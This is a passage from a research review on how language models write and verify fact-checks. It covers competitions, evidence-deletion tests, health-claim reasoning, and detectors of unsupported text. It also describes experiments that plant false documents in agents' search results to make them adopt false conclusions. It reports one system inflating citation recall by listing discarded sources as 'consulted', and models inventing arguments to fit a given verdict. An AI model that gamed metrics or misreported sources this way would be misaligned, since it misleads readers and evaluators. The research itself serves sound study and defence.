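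### A list of sentences can score well

In 2026 the QRAFT team helped set up an article-writing competition at CheckThat!, a yearly series of shared tests for automatic fact-checking. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes the inability to build coherent arguments from the evidence as the main weakness of generated articles. Entrants received 1,158 claims with verdicts and source documents. Their score was the average of four automatic measures: entailment with the expert's article, citation precision, citation recall, and the share of the supplied sources that the article cited.

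*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a system that came second of 11 teams with articles that contained no prose written by a model. The program wrote a fixed opening line, copied one sentence from each source, introduced by "According to" and the name of the website, and added a closing line. A small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, only helped to choose which sentence to copy. In trials, articles that Qwen3 models wrote in full scored lower than the template articles.

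Such a program outputs almost exactly the bare list from the bus-lane example. It scored 0.341 on entailment, the second-highest score of any team. The organisers' baseline, GPT-5-mini with a simple prompt, scored 0.298, and the overall winner scored 0.278.

The way the competition computed entailment explains much of this. A program split the generated article and the expert's article into chunks of three sentences, looked for each chunk's best match in the other article, and averaged the results. Shuffling the chunks would not change the score. The step from the opening date in one paragraph to the verdict in another affects the score only if it fits within three sentences. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge this and say that their result concerns scoring, not the quality of writing.

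The third-placed entry, *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026), shows a similar gap between using sources and explaining a verdict. It used Llama-3.1-8B and a program that cleaned up the evidence and citations. Its articles cited 90% of the supplied sources, against 33% for the baseline, but entailment was practically the same at 0.295. Part of the 90% came from a closing sentence that listed as "consulted" sources the system had discarded as empty or irrelevant.

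Truong and Tian conclude that reproducing the expert's reasoning is the hard part of the task. That is probably true, but a measure on which a template beats nearly everyone is weak evidence for it. The same problem affects a test of whether giving the model the verdict helps. With the verdict in the prompt, citation precision on 200 development claims rose from 0.05 to 0.21, but entailment rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. These scores don't show whether the articles explained the verdict better.

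In *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026) worked more directly on the argument. Their system, which ran on Qwen2.5-32B, used a planner to state one main reason for the verdict, three to six supporting points and any caveats before it wrote an article. Its entailment score was 0.245, below the baseline. But its articles were limited to 450 words, while the experts' averaged 2,105, so they could match only a fraction of the experts' content. Hasan and colleagues still name the connection between evidence and claim as the main problem they had left to solve.

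### Why models might summarise instead of arguing

No experiment has yet isolated the cause, so the following explanations are hypotheses. They could all be partly right.

QRAFT's planner takes notes on each source separately. The significance of a fact often depends on a fact in another source, as the significance of the emissions figure depends on how much the air gains, so the notes keep the facts but may lose the relation between them. Sahnan and colleagues acknowledge that their notes may not preserve all the context, especially for complex claims. The plain prompt, which skipped the notes, scored slightly higher for evidence, but a two-point difference over twelve articles is inconclusive.

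**Warrants have no source to cite.** The most important sentence in the bus-lane article is "a measure cannot prevent deaths before it exists". No document in the file contains it, so a system that requires a source for every sentence may leave it out. Hasan and colleagues told their writer to end every factual sentence with a citation, and their editor to rewrite or remove any cited sentence that its source does not support. Such rules are sensible protection against hallucination, but they may discourage the sentences that make an argument. Scoring can also discourage them. When Galat and Rizoiu added one sentence to the template's opening, entailment fell by 0.032. That sentence was boilerplate, not a warrant, so the result shows only that the score can fall when text has no counterpart in the expert's article.

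**People leave warrants out too.** Toulmin described writing that leaves its warrants implicit, and a model that learned from such writing would do the same. This can't be the full explanation, because published fact-checks spell out their reasoning, and models' training data presumably includes thousands of them.

A model that receives the verdict "false" along with the evidence can state both without working out how they connect. One of the interviewed fact-checkers had seen models make up arguments to fit a verdict, which suggests that the verdict can influence the text more than the evidence does. If so, a model that had to reach the verdict itself might explain it better, though it would also get some verdicts wrong.

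The models may have been too weak. GPT-4o-mini starts writing its answer at once, whereas newer models can work through a problem first. Sahnan and colleagues want to add a step in which the system analyzes the claim and the evidence before drafting. The simplest useful experiment would be to give a current reasoning model the same 12 climate claims with the same plain prompt, and have fact-checkers rate the articles blind on the same scale. If the score for evidence rose from 3.62 to near 4.79, most of the other explanations would matter much less.

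## Verdicts that do not depend on the evidence

QRAFT received each verdict from human fact-checkers and only had to explain it. A system that must also reach the verdict may reach one that does not depend on the evidence, like the model that still called the bus-lane claim false after the documents changed. It can take the verdict from memorised knowledge and present the supplied sentences as its reason. The same fault occurs in single sentences when a model post-rationalises a citation.

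Judging a claim from memorised knowledge instead of the evidence may be harmless when the claim is old and well known, but it does harm when that knowledge is wrong or out of date, or when a new claim only resembles an old one.

### Judging a claim without evidence

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, had five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters judge claims, first with no evidence and then with the sentences that settle each claim. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, the evidence raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 62% to 82%. On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate, it raised the model's accuracy only from 83% to 84%.

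A score of 84% on the climate claims therefore shows almost nothing about whether the model used the evidence. The 83% doesn't measure only knowledge either, because the published recall figures imply that about 72% of the claims have the same answer, and a program that always gave that answer would score 72%. Averages also can't show where a particular verdict came from. Finding that out requires asking about the same claim again without the evidence.

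### Removing the cited sentences

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, built a test of this kind, which they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation. It works as follows:

1. A model receives a claim and a set of sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and lists the sentences it relied on.
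2. A program deletes the listed sentences.
3. The model judges the same claim from the sentences that remain.
4. The deletion and the new judgement repeat until the program has deleted cited sentences four times.

The full set of sentences is enough to decide every claim in the test, so a model whose verdict depends on the sentences it cites should switch to "not enough information" when those sentences are deleted. Accuracy is still measured against the original verdict, so lower accuracy after a deletion is better.

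The main measure is immediate sensitivity, the share of the original accuracy that disappears with the first deletion:

> immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

Here a₀ is the accuracy with all the sentences and a₁ the accuracy after the first deletion. On FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 87.24% and a sensitivity of 54.91%. Its accuracy after the first deletion was therefore 87.24% × (1 − 0.5491) = 39.3%, so on nearly four claims in ten it still gave the original verdict without any of the sentences it had cited as its reason.

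A second measure is calculated the same way, but with the accuracy after the fourth deletion. The table shows both measures converted back into accuracies on FEVER. The last two rows are for versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Deng and colleagues trained further.

| Model | All sentences | After first deletion | After fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
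| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell almost entirely because models abstained. They very rarely switched between "support" and "refute", and the highest rate of switching on any of the four sets of claims was 3%.

Ordinary fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy on complete evidence while making its verdicts less sensitive to missing evidence. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER claims paired with their evidence, and its accuracy with all the sentences rose from 83.08% to 96.18%. But its immediate sensitivity dropped from 43.79% to 10.75%, and three further deletions changed practically nothing. A newsroom that compared the two models only on accuracy would pick the less sensitive one.

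Deng and colleagues attribute this to reliance on memorised knowledge, but their choice of training data probably explains part of it. They left out claims for which the right answer was "not enough information", so "support" and "refute" were the only correct answers during fine-tuning, which would have taught the model to stop giving the third. That would also have improved its accuracy, because the test left out these claims too, so every abstention counted as an error.

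### Training on missing evidence

Deng and colleagues' remedy, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), uses each training claim twice. In one copy the model sees all the sentences and has to give the right verdict and evidence. In the other the evidence is missing, and the model has to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

> loss = −log P(right verdict and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | claim, sentences without the evidence)

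Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 when the evidence is present, but gives abstention a probability of 0.1 when the evidence is missing. The penalty is 0.11 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Ordinary fine-tuning includes only the first penalty, so it would correct almost nothing in this model.

The second copy is useful only if all the evidence has been removed. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim but did not have to mark every sentence that could, so deleting the marked ones can leave others that also settle it. The model would then learn to abstain even when the evidence is sufficient. To reduce this problem, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-32B each pick out the supporting sentences, and added to the marked sentences any that a majority chose.

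REAL raised immediate sensitivity on FEVER to 99.06%, with accuracy half a point lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. On scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, subjects the model had not trained on, sensitivity was above 92%, compared with less than 10% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Accuracy carried over less well, at 74.86% on Climate-FEVER against 84.45% for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Deng and colleagues present REAL as keeping its fact-checking performance, which is true compared with the original Llama (69.35%) but not with the ordinary fine-tuned model. Some of the lost verdicts were poorly supported. The ordinary model gave the right verdict and cited at least one right sentence for only 61.85% of the climate claims, so on more than a fifth of them it gave the right verdict without citing any of the right evidence.

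The fairest comparison for REAL is with a model that trained on the extra evidence sentences but never on missing evidence. That model gave the right verdict with at least one correct evidence sentence for 74.86% of the climate claims, and REAL did so for 68.69%. Training on missing evidence therefore lowered the share of properly supported verdicts by about six points. Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several articles instead of a continuous document, and a model trained on missing evidence may classify them as insufficient. A newsroom might accept the lower share, since an editor can follow up an abstention but may never notice a lucky guess.

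### The sentences that remain

The main objection to Fact-Ablated Evaluation is that a model can have a good reason to repeat its verdict after the evidence it cited is deleted. Suppose a model has to check the claim that Queen is a British band, and two sentences in the supplied text each settle it. The model cites one, the program deletes it, and the model repeats its verdict based on the other. It has done nothing wrong, but the test counts this as a failure to depend on evidence. Deng and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate such cases from those in which the model answers from memory.

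Their own figures suggest that such cases are common. GPT-4o-mini's first answers cited only 70% of the sentences that the annotators had marked as evidence, so the other 30% remained after the first deletion. Its accuracy then fell from 39% after the first deletion to 19% after the fourth. Deleting sentences doesn't remove anything from a model's memory, so the correct verdicts it lost between those deletions presumably depended on the remaining text. The 19% is therefore a better estimate of how often the model could reach the correct verdict without evidence, though some evidence may remain even after four rounds.

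The objection also casts doubt on the 99%. An ideal reader who lost one of two sufficient sentences would keep the verdict, and so would score below 100% on sensitivity. REAL may have learned to abstain whenever the sentence it relies on most is missing. Deng and colleagues could check this by having people read a sample of the shortened texts and judge whether enough evidence was left.

One way to avoid the problem is to supply only passages unrelated to the claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) did this with open models in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, and the models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. That is far below GPT-4o-mini's 39%, although the two tests also used different models and claims.

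Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory inside the models. They recorded the internal state of a fine-tuning candidate just before it answered, once with the evidence and once with only the claim. As the program deleted sentences from the evidence, the untrained model's state moved towards the one it had with only the claim. Some movement is expected, since a prompt with less evidence is more like a prompt with none. The REAL model moved less under the same deletions, which is better evidence of memory, but the two models' ranges overlapped on the climate claims.

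### Right verdicts for other reasons

Fact-Ablated Evaluation tests the verdict and the list of cited sentences, but not the explanation, which is the part that readers of a fact-check use. *Beyond Verdicts* compares models' explanations with those of experts.

Its material is 84 false health claims, each of which cites a real scientific study and misrepresents it. For every claim, an expert review on the website HealthFeedback explains what is wrong. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B judged the same claims and explained their verdicts. GPT-5 then converted each explanation, whether by an expert or a model, into a reasoning graph, a chain with five parts:

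1. the claim
2. the context of the study, such as who took part
3. the study's findings
4. a premise that explains why the claim does not follow from the findings
5. the name of the fallacy, from a list of nine

The fourth part serves as a warrant. If a study found a benefit in 20 patients and the claim is that everyone would benefit, the premise might be that 20 patients are too few to represent everyone, and the fallacy would be hasty generalisation. GPT-5 had to copy the study's context, its findings and the premise word for word from the explanation, so that it could not improve the argument. An explanation that identifies two fallacies becomes two chains.

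A model's chain matches an expert's if both name the same fallacy and a panel of the three tested models rated their texts at least 3 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 5. This standard is generous, because the panel's instructions allowed a 3 for two arguments that address the same point but disagree about it.

A chain that doesn't match the expert's can still be a good argument, so the researchers put those chains through two more checks. In the first, GPT-5 wrote five questions about each part of the chain and answered them twice, once from the chain and once from the study. A researcher then compared the answers to see whether the study supported the chain. In the second, the panel rated whether the chain was relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict, and the researchers accepted only chains with full marks for both.

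The table gives the share of claims that each model correctly called incorrect, first from memory and then with the full study and a detailed prompt. The last two columns cover the chains from the explanations for those correct verdicts.

| Model | Correct verdicts from memory | Correct verdicts with the study | Chains that match the expert's | Chains accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 74.6% | 19.0% | 81.7% |
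| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 73.4% | 10.2% | 80.3% |

Few of the models' chains match the expert's, but about four in five passed the checks. For a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine, for example, the checks accepted two chains in GPT-5's graph. One identified the same hasty generalisation that the expert had found, and the other identified a fallacy of exclusion, meaning that the claim left out relevant evidence. A distorted claim often has several flaws, and an expert needs only one of them to refute it. The researchers conclude that the accuracy of verdicts substantially overstates the quality of reasoning. That conclusion holds if the models' arguments must match the expert's, but much less if any sound argument counts.

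#### Worse with the study than without it

All three models gave fewer correct verdicts after reading the study than from memory. Claude's accuracy fell the most. It endorsed 12.7% of the false claims from memory and 38.6% with the full study. GPT-5's endorsement rate rose from 7.5% to 15.9%, and Qwen's from 4.8% to 23.8%. But a smaller Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, did almost as well with the study (76.2%, from a single run) as without it (79.0%).

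The studies may be the cause. People cite a study for a false claim because the study seems to support it, and a model that reads the study will find the same apparent support. A model that works from memory can reject the claim because it sounds like familiar misinformation. The model may have seen the HealthFeedback review, which is public. The two tests also asked somewhat different questions, because the prompt with the study asked whether the claim represented the study faithfully.

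Whatever the cause, the memory column makes the good marks for explanations harder to interpret. If GPT-5 can reject 85% of the claims without the study, a sound explanation based on the study may justify a verdict that the model would have given anyway. The checks cover only the content of the explanation, not how the model reached its verdict. Deleting the relevant passages from the 84 studies and asking again would help show whether the verdicts depend on them.

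#### Limits of the study

Every claim in the set is false, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. The high scores from memory may partly reflect a tendency to reject health claims, and adding true claims to the set would show how large this effect is.

The checks also depend heavily on one researcher, who extracted the expert's reasoning from the reviews and compared the answers about the study, knowing which model had written each chain. When the comparison suggested that the study did not support a chain, the researcher looked again and often reversed the result. After this second look, the share of Qwen's chains that counted as supported but different from the expert's rose from 49.6% to 81.1%. The share rose by 12 points for GPT-5 and 13 for Claude. Without the second look, at most 60% of Qwen's chains could have passed, instead of 80%.

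In a test on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, which the models are less likely to have memorised, the models' verdicts were similar, with 70% to 80% correct. GPT-5's match with the experts rose to 64.7%, but ten claims are too few to say why.

### When the evidence is false

A verdict should depend on the evidence, but this dependence can be harmful when the evidence is wrong. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave Llama 3.1 8B real claims and the professional fact-check of each one, with the sentences that revealed the verdict removed. Shah then altered details in the sentences closest to the claim. Accuracy on English claims fell from 80.00% to 16.84% at the heavier of two levels of alteration. Deleting such sentences reduced accuracy less than altering them did.

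Shah treats the fall in accuracy as a failure, which it is for a deployed fact-checker. It is also partly a sign that verdicts depend on the evidence, because a model that reads altered evidence ought to reach a different verdict. Accuracy here covers only claims whose right verdict is "refuted", so the model is marked wrong whenever the altered evidence leads it to a different verdict. Two LLM judges also rated the explanations, and their scores fell more slowly than accuracy. This is partly to be expected, because three of the five criteria were political, sociocultural and linguistic bias, which altered evidence would hardly affect.

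Memorised knowledge can protect a model from false evidence. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine of twelve search agents with a program that writes a new document for every query and can make it false on purpose. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly. These questions are about Wikipedia subjects, and the models could answer many of them without any documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions can't be answered from memory, performance dropped almost to zero.

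A model that overrides a false source with what it remembers would therefore fail a deletion test, while a model that passes the test has less knowledge to draw on when a source is wrong. A human fact-checker whose document contradicts what they know would look for another document and tell readers about the conflict. The worst outcome is for the model to choose either the source or its memory without telling readers, because the article will look equally well sourced either way.

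### One planted document

Research agents should do better because they can look for another document. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks in which the true answer can be found only in scattered records. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent must combine a list of certificates with delivery schedules, and two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. The researchers then add a single false document, a short trade publication review that names a different supplier.

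With this one document, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the wrong answers were the planted one. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every task, but it stopped after 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45.

In follow-up tests, GPT-5.4 answered all 100 tasks correctly when it received all the records directly, and 91 when the false document was included. When it had to search for the records itself, it got 12 right in the run used for these tests. A general instruction to verify evidence raised that to 28, and instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 or 64. Those last instructions describe the trap, so the results show that the model can avoid it, but not how well it would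 handle an unfamiliar one. GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer in 84% of the tasks it had previously solved when the document was a trade review, 83% when it was an audit report, and 54% even when it was an anonymous forum post.

The setting is artificial in that no true document states the answer, so only the false one looks like a reply to the question. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, accuracy rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. The web usually has pages that state the true answer as well as pages that state a false one, although fact-checkers often do have to start from raw records when a claim is new.

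*Is Deep Research Reliable?* extends the test to long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents that supported it. They put these documents among the search results of two open research agents, each running on three different models. No report endorsed the false conclusion as its own when no documents were planted, but 54.7% did when one was. A second, third, fourth or fifth document raised the rate by at most six points.

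Documents that looked like scientific papers were the most persuasive (61.0%), ahead of blogs (53.0%), news articles (44.0%) and social media posts (37.5%). A document's position in the search results made almost no difference. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which could also search the live web, adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents seemed to come from prestigious institutions, but in 8% when the institutions were obscure.

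The researchers kept only documents that five models with web search had each classified as misleading. Three of those five, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, also powered agents that the documents misled. As in *DRNOISE*, the models could detect the problem when that was their only task but overlooked it during a longer one. A prompt to verify evidence and a second agent that checked the finished report both helped, but unevenly. With both measures, adoption ranged from 15% to 62% depending on the model.

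Accurate documents can also mislead. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed a detail in benchmark questions so that the answer changed, then planted accurate documents that answered the changed questions. Across 12 pairings of models and benchmarks, accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 points at most. In the bus-lane case, the equivalent would be an accurate report about a neighbouring city that did halve its road deaths. Every sentence that cites the report would have citation support, and the only error would be the unstated warrant that the city in question had the same result.

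### Evidence that agents meet early or often

An agent that reads a hundred pages can't give them all equal weight in its report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, studied which pages agents use. They tested six research agents on DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks chosen because two other agents had hallucinated heavily on them. They reconstructed each agent's steps from what the product displays to users, split the steps into atomic claims and planned actions, and checked each claim against the pages the agent had retrieved.

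Half the tasks have short answers, and 25 of those are questions that Zhan and colleagues altered until they had no answer.

| Agent | Claims with no support in any retrieved page | Claims that cite the wrong page | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 12% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 16% | 32% |
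| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 24% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0% | 80% |

The last two columns have to be read together. Salesforce's agent recognised most of the unanswerable questions but got none of the answerable ones right, so its caution was indiscriminate. Gemini's agent never recognised an unanswerable question. The tasks are a stress test, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

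Zhan and colleagues found that agents relied mostly on pages from early in their search, even though later pages were often more relevant. They call this an anchor effect. If it is real, an agent that finds a misleading page first will tend to build on it. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the work. Some skew towards the beginning is inevitable, because an error can only lead to later errors. Planned steps that built on an earlier hallucination were also rare, at less than 2% of all steps.

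The measurement may also exaggerate the anchor effect. Zhan and colleagues counted a passage as used if it supported one of the agent's claims, and they checked intermediate claims against everything retrieved. A passage from the first search could therefore support claims from any later stage, while one from the last search could support only the few that remained.

The second pattern is an apparent preference for repeated evidence. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages together and compared groups of about equal relevance. Agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, and all six agents ignored small groups more often. But a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger groups had more chances to be counted. An agent that picked 5% of passages at random would use about 10% of groups of two and 26% of groups of six. The agents may therefore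 have no preference for repetition itself. Even so, a mistake copied across ten websites is more likely to reach the report than a correction on one.

The anchor effect seems to contradict the experiments with planted documents, where late exposure did the most damage. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the document before starting their research, 44.2% when they saw it midway and 85.5% when they saw it just before writing. *Lazy Grounding* also found a stronger effect for later documents. But the planted documents answered the question directly, whereas an ordinary page found late in a search may only add detail. An agent that sees a document just before writing also has no time for further searches that might contradict it.

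The way models read long prompts could also explain both patterns. Bernardelle and colleagues moved the evidence for a claim to different positions in a prompt filled with irrelevant text, and accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was near the beginning or the end. With the evidence four fifths of the way through a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B judged only 44% of the climate claims correctly, compared with 83% when it had no evidence at all. A research agent's first and last findings tend to be near the beginning and end of its prompt, but the pages from the middle of its search, which may include the one that contradicts the rest, are not.

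## How unsupported text is detected

Deleting the evidence and asking again works only for someone who can rerun the model, and an editor usually has only the finished article. Most detectors therefore work on the text itself. They first split it into atomic claims, such as the date some bus lanes opened, because each claim can be looked up separately, while the soundness of a whole 3,000-word article can't be looked up.

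### Counting the claims that hold up

FActScore, which appeared in 2023, set the pattern. A language model splits a text into atomic claims, a search step finds passages about each one, and a further prompt asks whether the passages support it. The score is factual precision:

> precision = S / T

T is the number of claims in the text and S is the number that the check found supported. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua* that short texts can get inflated scores because they make fewer claims. An article that stated only the opening date of the lanes would score 1.0.

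SAFE (2024) dealt with this by setting a target K, the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. VeriScore, from the same year, adopted the idea. Both combine precision with a recall term by taking the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

> recall = min(1, S / K)
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The choice of K is a judgement, and it can change which article scores higher. Suppose K is 60. One article contains 40 claims, of which 36 are supported, so its precision is 0.9, its recall 0.6 and its F1@K 0.72. Another contains 100 claims, of which 70 are supported, so its precision is 0.7, its recall 1 and its F1@K 0.82. The second article scores higher despite having 30 unsupported claims to the first one's 4. Any supported claim counts towards K, even if it has little to do with the question.

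The bare-list article about the bus lanes states three facts, all accurate, so S = 3, T = 3 and precision is 1.0. With K set to 3, recall and F1@K are also 1.0. The missing argument doesn't lower the score, which stays perfect even if the splitting step counts the verdict as a fourth claim and the checker agrees with it.

Adding the argument could even lower the score. The sound version of the article includes two results that the writer worked out and that appear in no document: the two-month limit on the lanes' effect and the estimate of seven deaths. A checker that looks for a supporting passage may reject both, which would lower precision from 3/3 to 3/5.

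This happens because the score adds up separate judgements, so shuffling the claims or deleting every "because" leaves it unchanged. An argument is a relation between claims, and splitting the text into a list removes that relation. If the writer has stated the warrant, the splitting step may extract it as a claim, and the checker can then examine it. If the writer has left it out, there is nothing to extract or mark wrong, and better search and splitting can't fix this.

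### Finer claims, or fewer of them

Recent work has mostly tried to improve how text is split into claims. *TriQua* includes the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Splitting it into the smallest possible claims separates the population from the date, which makes the population hard to check. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, but then a wrong year makes the entire claim count as false.

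TriQua stores the core statement as a triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers. The triple and each qualifier count as separate units, so if only the year is wrong, the checker marks that unit and the other two are still right.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already checked fact by fact. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 8 points out of 100 on average, and VeriScore's by nearly 9, so the gain is small. Partial credit is also of doubtful value in a fact-check. If the fall from 40 to 20 deaths had happened in a neighbouring city, most of the sentence's units would still count as correct, but the sentence would be worthless as evidence.

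Splitting a claim into pieces can also make checking less accurate. In tests where models received short claims along with the evidence for them, a plain prompt that judged the whole claim did better than TriQua, VeriScore and a third splitting method. With Qwen3.5-122B, the plain prompt had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms) of 87.6, compared with 83.5 for TriQua. Splitting methods reject the whole claim if they reject any piece, so a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true pieces will reject about 19% of true claims that have four pieces, if its errors are independent.

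*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence into separate claims only when that seems necessary. It represents each sentence as a graph, with a point for every entity and a line for every checkable connection stated between two entities. If the graph is in one piece and no two points are more than three lines apart, it checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each connection separately, then rewrites any it can't decide as narrower claims and searches again. With GPT-4o-mini, this took about 21 searches per text, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE.

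ElementCheck's error rates show the limits of these scores. With GPT-4o-mini, it caught 56% of the unsupported sentences in a set of long answers and wrongly flagged 13% of the supported ones. With GPT-5.1, it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 33%. At these rates, in an article of 60 sentences, six of them unsupported, the GPT-4o-mini version would flag about three unsupported sentences and about seven supported ones. The GPT-5.1 version would flag about five unsupported sentences and about 18 supported ones.

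Other checkers are not clearly better. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing scores 50%. Across three benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck reached 64.8%, VeriScore 64.5% and SAFE 53.5%. On the sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, the difference in how well they told supported from unsupported sentences could have been due to chance, though ElementCheck was better at separating false sentences from ones that the evidence could not settle. A difference between a factual precision of 0.83 for one system and 0.81 for another therefore means little by itself. Wang and colleagues add that checking sentence by sentence only partly covers causal inference, which the bus-lane verdict depends on, and evidence spread over several paragraphs.

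### Lists that contain the reasoning

Precision also doesn't measure what a text leaves out. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark that scores completeness without assuming that an answer is a set of independent facts. Some questions have many acceptable answers, and a good reply needs several of them but no particular one. Others involve steps whose order matters.

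Before anyone grades an answer, the benchmark's makers write down how a good one is organised. They can specify single facts, lists in which everything is required, lists in which "at least two of these seven" will do, ordered processes, and relationships between things. Fixed rules then turn this plan into about 15 yes-or-no checks, each ranked as critical, valuable or background. An LLM judge marks each check as met (M), partly met (P), missing (S) or contradicted (C), and the score within each rank is:

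> score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer that meets six checks, partly meets two, misses three and contradicts one scores (6 + 1 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 3 + 2) = 0.38. If it had not addressed the contradicted check, it would have scored 7/12 = 0.58. The overall score weights critical checks at 0.6, valuable ones at 0.3 and background at 0.1.

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. Its answers contradicted 4% of the checks and missed 29%, while those of Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted under 3% and missed 39%. Most failures were omissions, which a measure of precision would not detect. Gemini's score rose to 73.7% when the question named the object in the photograph, so part of the difficulty was recognising it.

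A rubric of this kind can include the reasoning. For the bus-lane article, it could check that the text "explains that the lanes opened too late to affect more than two months of 2025", and the bare list would fail. But someone must already know the argument to write that check. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted GAMUT's rubrics from web research, and trained annotators revised them in several rounds. For a new political claim, writing the rubric would amount to doing the fact-check. GAMUT tests little reasoning, as only 6% of its questions have a relationship among their required points.

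### Signs of guessing inside the model

Some detectors consult no source at all and look for signs that the model was guessing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on the fact that a model that knows an answer tends to repeat it, while a guess changes from one attempt to the next. The model answers the same question several times. A second model sorts the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

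> SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

P(c) is the share of answers in group c. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026) gives more weight to answers to which the model assigned higher probability.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question of when the bus lanes opened. Seven give November 2025, two give January 2025 and one gives summer 2024. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because "it opened in November 2025" and "the opening was in late 2025, in November" share few tokens but give the same date.

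If the model had learned the wrong date, all ten answers might give January 2025, and the entropy would be 0. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), semantic entropy detects only confabulations, a subset of hallucinations. Here the term covers only arbitrary errors, which change when the model tries again. NIST's guidance uses it more broadly.

The method has to be adapted for long texts, because no two articles match as a whole. Chakrabarti's version scores one claim at a time and sorts the answers (25 in that study) into three groups, which support the claim, contradict it or stay neutral. The score is the entropy across these groups, so it can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. It is 0 if all 25 answers support a claim, but also if all 25 contradict it. Errors that follow from an earlier error in the same text also get low scores.

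#### Probes

Sampling 25 extra articles takes a lot of compute. A probe avoids this by using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe is a small classifier that researchers train to tell sound sentences from faulty ones, using activations from sentences they have already identified as one or the other. It then runs alongside the model and adds almost no computation.

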